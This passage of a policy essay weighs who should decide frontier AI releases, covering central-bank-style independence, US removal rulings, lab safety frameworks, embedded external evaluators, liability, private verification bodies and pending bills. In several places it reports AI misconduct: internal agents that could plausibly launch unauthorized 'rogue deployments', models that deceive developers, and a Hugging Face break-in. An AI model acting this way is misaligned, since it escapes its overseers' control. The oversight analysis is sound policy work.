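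| The legislature can oversee the agency | Committees can compare inflation with the goal |
| Officials value their reputation enough to stick to the goal | Central bankers want a record of stable prices |

Even the Fed does not meet all of them in everything it does. Money and Banking warns that large bond purchases are less well understood than rate changes and may do more to redistribute wealth.

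Frontier AI has no equivalent of the inflation rate. Congress could tell an agency to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, but nobody could tell whether the agency had succeeded. Bank regulators have a similar problem, since they cannot measure the chance of a future crisis precisely. Tucker wants politicians to set or approve how much stress the banking system should be able to withstand. Congress could similarly require that an AI model's safeguards hold for a month against ten skilled testers with a budget of $1 million. An agency could check that, though the test would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

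Public preferences about AI are also less settled. Tucker contrasts financial stability, which nearly everyone wants, with environmental policy, where people disagree about the goal. AI has elements of both. Hardly anyone wants a model to help a terrorist make a pathogen, but people disagree about how fast AI should advance. The groups that sued five AI companies in November want further development halted, while President Trump has praised the labs for policing themselves.

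Nobody knows much about the effects of the available tools for regulating AI, either. Economists disagree about how much a rate rise will reduce inflation and how quickly, but they have decades of data. If an agency delays a model's release by two months, the public may be safer because the lab spends the time fixing its safeguards, or no safer because a rival releases something similar. Outside experts could help assess such a policy, but many of them depend on the labs for access to models.

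Decisions about the pace of AI clearly fail the condition on distribution and power. An agency that delays one lab's model gives that lab's competitors a lead. If the agency lets companies deploy models that can do most office work, it affects millions of livelihoods, and a policy adjustment the following month will not undo the change. It may also decide who gets early access to a model that finds software flaws. Tucker would keep such decisions with elected politicians even if an agency could make them more competently.

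Tucker's criticism of bank supervision may be the closest warning for AI. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it incompatible with democratic values. An AI regulator would likewise see confidential test results and security plans, and could say little in public about why it had allowed a model's release. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he also argues that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's objectives are too vague and conflicting to justify its insulation from politics.

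### What motivates officials and politicians

Alesina and Tabellini model the incentives of politicians and officials, whose results depend on effort, talent and luck. A politician wants to do just well enough to win re-election, while an official wants professional peers to think highly of his talent. If people are very unsure who has talent, good results reveal more about it, so the official works harder. The politician works less hard, because the election depends more on factors that effort cannot change.

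Luck also affects who has more reason to work, as a calculation from their model shows. If the official values a reputation as much as the politician values office, and talent and luck each have a variance of 1, the marginal reward for effort is 0.50 for the official and 0.28 for the politician. If the variance of talent rises to 3, the official's reward rises to 0.75 and the politician's falls to 0.20. If the variance of talent stays at 1 and that of luck rises to 9, the official's reward falls to 0.10 and the politician's to 0.13, so the politician has slightly more reason to work.

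Both changes are plausible for AI. Nobody has a long record of regulating frontier models, so talent for it is very uncertain, which favors an official. But catastrophes are rare, so a run of safe years may owe more to luck than to good regulation. An official who blocks a dangerous model also cannot show that it would have caused a disaster. On this reasoning, the case for officials is stronger for work that outsiders can check soon afterwards, such as running a biosecurity evaluation, than for judgments about rare catastrophes.

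A companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), considers officials with several tasks. Politicians do better where society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where compensating losers is important. Officials do better where politicians think too short-term or where vested interests have a lot at stake. Frontier AI has all of these features. Workers who lose their jobs may need compensation that only a legislature can vote for, and a handful of very rich companies have a lot at stake in every rule. The theory supports dividing the work, with Congress deciding who bears the costs and an independent body producing the evidence that labs would most like to influence.

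### Would politicians keep a promise to block a model?

AI policy also has a commitment problem. Suppose Congress announces that no lab may release a model without strong safeguards. A lab then spends billions of dollars training a model that lacks them. Customers are waiting for it, investors are nervous, and a Chinese rival is a few months behind. The downsides of blocking the model now look larger than they did when Congress made the rule, so officials are tempted to grant an exception.

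Labs can anticipate this. Say the safeguards cost $2 billion and a blocked release would cost the lab $20 billion. The lab will build the safeguards only if it thinks the chance of being blocked without them is more than 10 percent. If officials gave way the last three times, the lab may reasonably guess that the chance is lower. As with inflation, a policy can fail because people correctly predict that the government will abandon it. Congress gave way when it exempted the Boeing 737 MAX from a deadline it had set for a cockpit alert system.

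Governments also need to keep promises of leniency. They may promise not to punish labs that report their own accidents, then face pressure to punish them when a report causes outrage. Labs that expect this will report less. An agency that expects to deal with the same companies for years, and whose leaders do not face voters, has more reason to keep its word.

The comparison with inflation is weaker than it looks. In the Barro-Gordon model, society gains nothing in the end when policymakers give in to the temptation to inflate. Releasing an AI model early can bring real benefits, such as faster medical research, so an exception to the rules may be a sensible response to new evidence. When the Commerce Department withdrew its restriction on Anthropic's models in June, it may have given in to pressure or learned that the danger was smaller than it had thought. An independent agency would find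 it just as hard to show outsiders which had happened.

International competition also needs a different remedy. Two countries may each prefer that both slow down, but each may race because it expects the other to. Making the American regulator independent would not reassure China unless China could check what American labs were doing. Independence could also make an agreement harder to reach, since the president would be negotiating over a policy that the regulator controlled.

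A government can limit its own future choices without creating an independent agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator's safety standards should never fall below a level already set, and that the whole plan should expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. The ban on lowering standards would reduce the incentive to lobby for weaker ones. It could also prevent the regulator from relaxing a costly standard that turned out to do little good, so the expiry date is a sensible safeguard.

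In the United States, an ordinary statute is already a fairly strong commitment because, as Tucker observes, it is hard to repeal. If Congress bans a certain kind of release and gives the agency no power to waive the ban, a lab has to persuade both houses and usually the president to lift it. Independence is more useful for decisions that need frequent adjustment, such as interest rates.

### Why US courts protect the Fed

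Congress may not be able to make an AI agency as independent as the Fed. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two officials from other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In that order, *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court rejected the argument that the Fed's governors would be next. It called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025).

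On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases that made this distinction clearer. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a six-to-three ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect officials like its commissioners from dismissal at will. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and he considered all three executive work.

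Roberts also denied that independent agencies are apolitical. He argued that protecting officials from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress, which can influence them through budgets and hearings. The Court considers this one reason the arrangement is unconstitutional, though someone who wants elected legislators to control AI might see it as an advantage.

The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud, and Trump tried to dismiss her. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not told her what the evidence was or given her a proper chance to respond. It also held that this limit on removal is constitutional and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. It did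 not decide whether the allegations, if proved, would justify removing her.

The majority relied on the early national banks to show that the founding generation wanted monetary policy kept away from presidents. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the two decisions hard to reconcile, asking, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?", as quoted by Talking Points Memo. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the Fed's status, saying that uncertainty could cause turmoil in the US and world economies.

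Neither reason would help a new AI commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for parallels from the founding era when other agencies claim protection, and no early Congress set up an independent body to license dangerous inventions. Markets also would not panic over the loss of protection for an agency that did not yet exist. Congress probably could not solve the problem by giving the Fed authority over AI. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to suggest that the Fed could take on regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

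If Congress passed such a law anyway, a court would probably strike down only the job protection and leave the commission's powers in place, as the Supreme Court has usually done with other agencies. Members of Congress might vote for a powerful AI commission because they trusted its independence, and end up giving those powers to an agency the president controlled. They could avoid this by writing that the commission's powers lapse if its members lose their protection, but then a successful lawsuit would leave no regulator.

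Congress has more freedom with a body that only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court noted that such work can be "merely in aid of the legislative function", and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its functions. Congress could therefore create a testing office like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office could evaluate models and publish its findings, but could not block a release.

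### The German court and the European Central Bank

Tucker notes that Germany's constitution formally permits no independent agency except the central bank, though he doubts that practice is so strict. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts the bank's independence but insists that it stay within a narrow mandate, because independence is an exception to democratic control.

In May 2020 that court ruled that the European Central Bank, which had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds, had not shown that it weighed its inflation goal against the purchases' effects on savers, house prices and failing companies. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the program in 2018, but the German judges refused to follow that ruling. They said Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months. The European Central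 Bank supplied documents, the Bundestag accepted them in July, and the purchases continued.

The episode shows how hard it is to keep a mandate narrow, even in monetary policy. Bond purchases meant to raise inflation also affected pensions and rents. Almost any decision about the pace of AI would have side effects at least as broad, so an independent AI regulator would find it very hard to show a German court that it had stayed out of economic policy.

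### Proposals for an independent AI regulator

The proposal closest to the Fed's design comes from a private author. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) sets out a legislative program, and Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI* describes the commission that program would create. Seven members confirmed by the Senate would serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause. They would certify frontier models before release and publish safety assessments. The stated reason is that the institution governing AI must outlast any one administration. The commission would fund itself so that Congress could not use its budget as leverage.

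The *Slaughter* ruling, which came ten weeks after Lumiere published the program, undermines the program's central feature. Certifying a company's product is executive work by Roberts's definition, so the president could probably dismiss all seven members. The funding might survive, since in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which also comes from outside the annual budget. But the regulator would then be protected from Congress and not from the president, which is the opposite of what someone worried about presidential power would want.

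ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the government's AI testing institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. It argues that advanced AI threatens national security and that the American people must stay in control of the technology. Those are good reasons to create a permanent regulator with its own staff and budget, but poor reasons to shield it from presidential control, because courts give presidents more authority over national security than over almost anything else.

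The Trump administration has considered a looser kind of independence. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported on a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and take advice from industry. Labs had complained that officials were improvising when they slowed the release of new models, and the plan would give labs more certainty. The regulator would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed similar bodies. But the president can probably now dismiss members of the Securities and Exchange Commission too, so the new regulator could protect labs from surprise letters but not from a president determined to get a particular result.

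## Should labs or private assessors decide?

In most industries, a company can sell a new product without asking the government first. Drugs, reactors and airliners are exceptions that Congress made one at a time. Defenders of lab discretion want frontier models to follow the general rule. They argue that when an official refuses a product, nobody sees the medical research or new businesses it would have made possible, so the official rarely has to answer for the loss.

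Labs also know their models better than outsiders do and have far more staff to study them than any regulator. The EU unit that evaluates models, for example, had 36 people when enforcement began. A lab can also switch off a model on its own servers within hours. Anthropic did so in June, but in response to a government letter, which shows that officials can move quickly too.

Londoño also expects any agency that approves models to favor established companies and punish those that politicians dislike. He thinks the danger is greater for AI than for other products because people use it to create expressive content. His concern gained some support in 2026, when a federal judge found that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism. But he wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulators, rather than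 leaving labs to decide alone.

The argument from liberty puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to forbid a release, but it does not give a company the right to endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

Labs can make a legal version of the same argument. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how the First Amendment would apply to a model's algorithms, weights and answers.

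They think courts would probably protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A trial judge and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Its ruling is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court never heard the case.

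Weights are more like object code, since they instruct a computer and nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them for these reasons. A lab would reply that it trains a model to have certain values and to refuse certain requests, much as an editor decides what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would hold if a company left those choices to an AI tool, so the question is open.

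Even if weights are speech, the government could probably restrict them because of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function. Similar reasoning would support a ban on publishing weights that help a beginner make a pathogen.

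A model's answers have a better claim to protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person using the model, and the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A court could well uphold an official's order blocking a model until it stops giving instructions for growing a dangerous virus. But an order blocking the model until it stops calling the president's tariffs a failure is censorship, whatever statute the official cites.

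Requiring approval before release raises a further problem, because US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think that if the government banned publication of AI research by classifying it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more lenient toward a licensing procedure for models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the leading case on such procedures, the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for censoring films. The Court required that a censor decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a judge promptly review the decision.

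The First Amendment probably lets Congress require approval for dangerous AI models. An approval law would be safest in court if it had a published standard, a short deadline for decisions and quick judicial review. The present informal system, the secret testing framework of August 2026, has none of these, which makes it harder to defend.

### How a lab decides today

Each of the three leading labs has a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a capability "high" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "critical" if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

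Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model reaches one, a governance body inside the company must accept a written argument that the model is safe before general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The board could change the policy after consulting a trust that has the power to choose directors. Neither company needs the agreement of anyone outside it.

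The policies also change quickly. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy, which the company calls "voluntary", took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A lab may have good reasons to revise a threshold when its tests go out of date, but a federal agency could not normally change a rule so quickly.

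When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and so speed up AI development in ways that might be hard to control. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests designed to measure this. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do those jobs and that the risk was very low.

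Few outsiders could have judged the question better than the people who do the work. But these employees worked for the company that wanted to sell the model, and there were only 16 of them. Even if 16 employees chosen at random all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

In November, outside experts questioned Anthropic's judgment of the newer models it had by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), she said that, on her reading of the policy, the threshold for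 "dramatic acceleration" had been reached. Anthropic's own reading determines what safeguards it applies.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers used to see models mainly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

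Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes from this information that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but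 it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The first large result came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company didn't want to give other developers information that would help them move faster, which is a serious reason, since publishing it could add to the danger. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument, though a congressional committee could avoid this by demanding the full version. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal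 that Congress subpoena the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

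Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That restriction keeps the public uninformed about internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened. In return, Transluce has kept some independence, since it takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will report which of its access requests the company refused.

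Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that put six people at OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

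Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff.

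Private assessments make it harder for a lab to mislead the public about its models, but the lab still decides whether to release them. If an evaluator reports that a model is too dangerous, the lab can release it anyway and decline to invite the evaluator back.

### Who gains from a release and who bears the risk?

Suppose a release would earn a lab $5 billion but carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. But a lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and the release looks profitable. The release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if customers gain more than $15 billion beyond what they pay, and the lab has no financial reason to check whether they do.

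The numbers are invented, and executives care about more than profit. They live in the same world as everyone else, and many joined the field because they worried about its dangers. But a careful lab must also consider what its rivals will do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless lab could therefore lower the standard at others. Voters can't correct this at an election because they don't choose the labs' executives or directors.

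In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed similar doubts in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also wrote that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and protection for staff who go public when other channels fail. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

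Thirteen people are a small part of the workforce, so the letter is weak evidence of what most employees think. But it does weaken the claim that labs should decide because they know most, since executives make the decision and the knowledge belongs largely to their staff.

### Could lawsuits replace prior approval?

Liability would leave the release decision with the lab and make it pay for the harm it causes. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works well when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and that it saves the cost of supervising companies that never cause an accident. It works badly when a company can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued.

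Frontier AI fits the first half of that description and, for large disasters, the second half too. A lab that damages another company's servers can afford to pay, and the victim knows whom to sue. But if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the victims may never learn that a model was involved. In the example above, the $1 trillion lab could pay only 5 percent of the damage, so its incentive to prevent the catastrophe would be correspondingly weak.

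The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, he would let courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, so that the lab pays for the risk while it still has money. He would also require labs to carry insurance. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has seen, which is no easier for them than for an agency.

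Liability wouldn't let Congress avoid a decision either. Legislators would probably have to require the insurance, and they could also decide whether a victim must prove carelessness. Congress chose to shield the nuclear industry with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what reactor operators must pay after an accident. Liability is a useful addition for harms that a lab can pay for, but it can't replace a decision in advance on open weights, because a court judgment can't retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

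### Private regulators for hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose something between an agency and self-regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Each lab would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would audit them and withdraw the licenses of those that failed.

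Private regulators could pay AI experts market salaries and change their methods without going through the long federal rulemaking process. Elected officials would still decide how much risk to accept. In theory, this is a sensible division between questions of value and questions of fact.

But a lab would choose and pay its own regulator, so it would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high grades to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this. Auditors can spot a lenient regulator where bad results appear quickly, as with fraud carried out through chatbots. They would struggle with rare catastrophes, because a clean record may only be luck.

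Proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) apply a similar idea to frontier AI. An IVO is a licensed private body that assesses a lab's models and safety practices. California's SB 813 of 2025 contained an early version. As introduced, the bill would have given labs that volunteered for certification a defense against some lawsuits. IVOs would have had less power under the bill than Hadfield and Clark's regulators would have, because a lab could still release a model without a certificate.

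### What the Constitution lets a private assessor do

There are limits on the powers Congress can give private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces these limits to two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that bound every other producer in the district. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies regulate their competitors.

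Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The boards were subordinate to the commission, which supervised their work.

The 2025 telephone-subsidy case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, shows that an agency may need to supervise a private company only lightly. A private company estimates the subsidy fund's expenses, and the challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamps its figures. The Court answered that a private recommendation is acceptable if it can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The commission also appoints the company's board and approves its budget.

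Lower courts disagree about whether Congress can let private bodies enforce rules. A federal law lets a private authority investigate and fine people in horse racing, subject to review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit appeals court held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because its penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or one of its judges suspends them, and because the FTC can't stop it from opening a case. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because the FTC can review penalties and could write rules requiring the authority to ask permission before acting. The challengers' decision to attack the whole law also mattered there, because it required them to show that the law could never operate validly. The Congressional Research Service reports that both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in and that their petitions were pending in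 early September.

The most useful court case for AI policy involves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices stockbrokers. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure, which would have closed the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. In a preliminary ruling, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the commission had a chance to act, but allowed FINRA's own hearing to continue.

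Congress could give an IVO any of the following powers over a lab. The likely outcomes follow from these cases.

| Power | Likely outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Advise an agency to block a model | Valid, because the agency decides |
| Refer a suspected violation to an agency | Valid, because the agency decides whether to pursue it |
| Certify a model and so earn the lab a legal benefit | Probably valid if an agency can review and cancel certificates |
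| Certify a model when no lab may release one without a certificate | Probably valid only if the lab can take a refusal to an agency promptly |
| Block a model at once, with agency review afterwards | Uncertain, and doubtful under the Fifth Circuit's and D.C. Circuit's reasoning |
| Block a model with no official able to overrule | Invalid |

Certification is the hardest to classify because its effect depends on the rest of the law. Refusing a lab a certificate amounts to a ban if the law forbids release without one, but only denies the lab a legal advantage if the certificate's sole use is to help it in court. A lab facing bankruptcy during a six-month review would have an argument much like Alpine's. Its case would be stronger if its competitors owned or controlled the IVO, as in *Carter Coal*.

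Congress could avoid most of this trouble by treating a block as a recommendation that takes effect when an official signs it. In an emergency, getting the signature might take an hour. The official could accept nearly every recommendation and still satisfy the test in *Consumers' Research*, but the test does not require the official to understand the model. The FAA had the final say on the Boeing 737 MAX and approved it without knowing what its flight-control software could do.

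Congress might instead try to make the IVO more accountable by creating it in a statute and letting the president appoint its board. A court could then treat it as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railroad Amtrak in 2015, and the ban on private delegation would no longer apply. But Congress would have to give it an intelligible principle to follow, its leaders might have to be appointed as federal officers, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them.

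## What would current proposals leave to Congress, regulators and labs?

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least eight plans for governing frontier AI, and none had become law. Some would require labs to undergo tests or assessments but let them decide whether to release a model. Others would let a cabinet secretary stop a dangerous model, and a few would have Congress itself ban or pause a kind of AI. The leading labs have also written proposals.

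### Hawley and Blumenthal: test first, legislate later

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) want the government to gather evidence before Congress decides who may block a model. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced that September, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department the material it needs, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

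The bill penalizes a lab for skipping the tests but not if its model fails them. After testing, the department gives the lab a report on the risks it found and recommends ways to contain them. Even if the tests showed that a model deceives its developers, the lab could release it immediately. The ban on deployment also covers only access outside the developer's custody, so the lab could keep using the model internally.

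The test results are mainly for Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it every year. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The sponsors have therefore postponed the biggest decision, whether any official should be able to block a model. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and if Congress never acted on the plan, there would be no rule for using the test results.

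Congress would also keep control of the threshold for coverage. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. This requirement would stop an official from quietly exempting a favored company or extending the program to thousands of small ones, but it would also slow down sensible changes. If a new training method halved the computing power needed for a given capability, some dangerous models could fall outside the program until a new definition became law.

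The bill may give the energy secretary more power than its sponsors intended. It sets no deadline for the tests or the department's requests for material. A secretary who wanted to delay a launch could keep asking for more material, and the lab would risk breaking the law if it released the model before answering. The department may demand only what is "necessary to carry out the program", so a court could stop an obvious abuse, but a lawsuit might take longer than the delay.

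### The FRONTIER Act: assessors and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much broader plan, the Great American AI Act. Their June 2026 discussion draft also covered areas such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

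The duties depend on a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

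The IVO judges whether the lab's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. On the simplest reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass if its chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe were below one in 200. Many people would reject that trade-off. Congress would have chosen to weigh risks against benefits, but a private assessor would do the weighing, under a plan that a commerce official had approved.

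An IVO can recommend changes, and the lab has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The section on IVOs sets no penalty for a lab that answers on time and then does nothing. But if the IVO finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary can then issue a two-stage emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order can be narrow, for example by excluding certain customers or allowing release once a safeguard is in place.

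- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary must first give the lab a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary has to justify the order and must decide within 30 days.
- A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.

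Violating either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison.

A lab can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic had less recourse under the 2018 export act when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. But until a final order follows a provisional one, courts may hear only claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary lets the provisional order expire, the bill provides no other route to court. An official could therefore delay a launch by 45 days without defending the decision before a judge, although a second provisional order against the same release would require new facts.

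Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months, but it would not vote on orders. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security, who would write most of the rules, without a Senate vote. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Exempting companies would therefore not require Congress, but covering smaller ones would take a new statute. This protects startups, but if training methods keep improving and dangerous models need less computing power, the under secretary would need to lower the thresholds rather than raise them.

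The most important clause for presidential power makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any other action taken on that ground. The clause would have blocked the June letter to Anthropic if officials had given catastrophic risk as their reason. Officials might still use export law by giving a different reason, such as use by a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether that was their real reason.

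### Bans, pauses and kill switches

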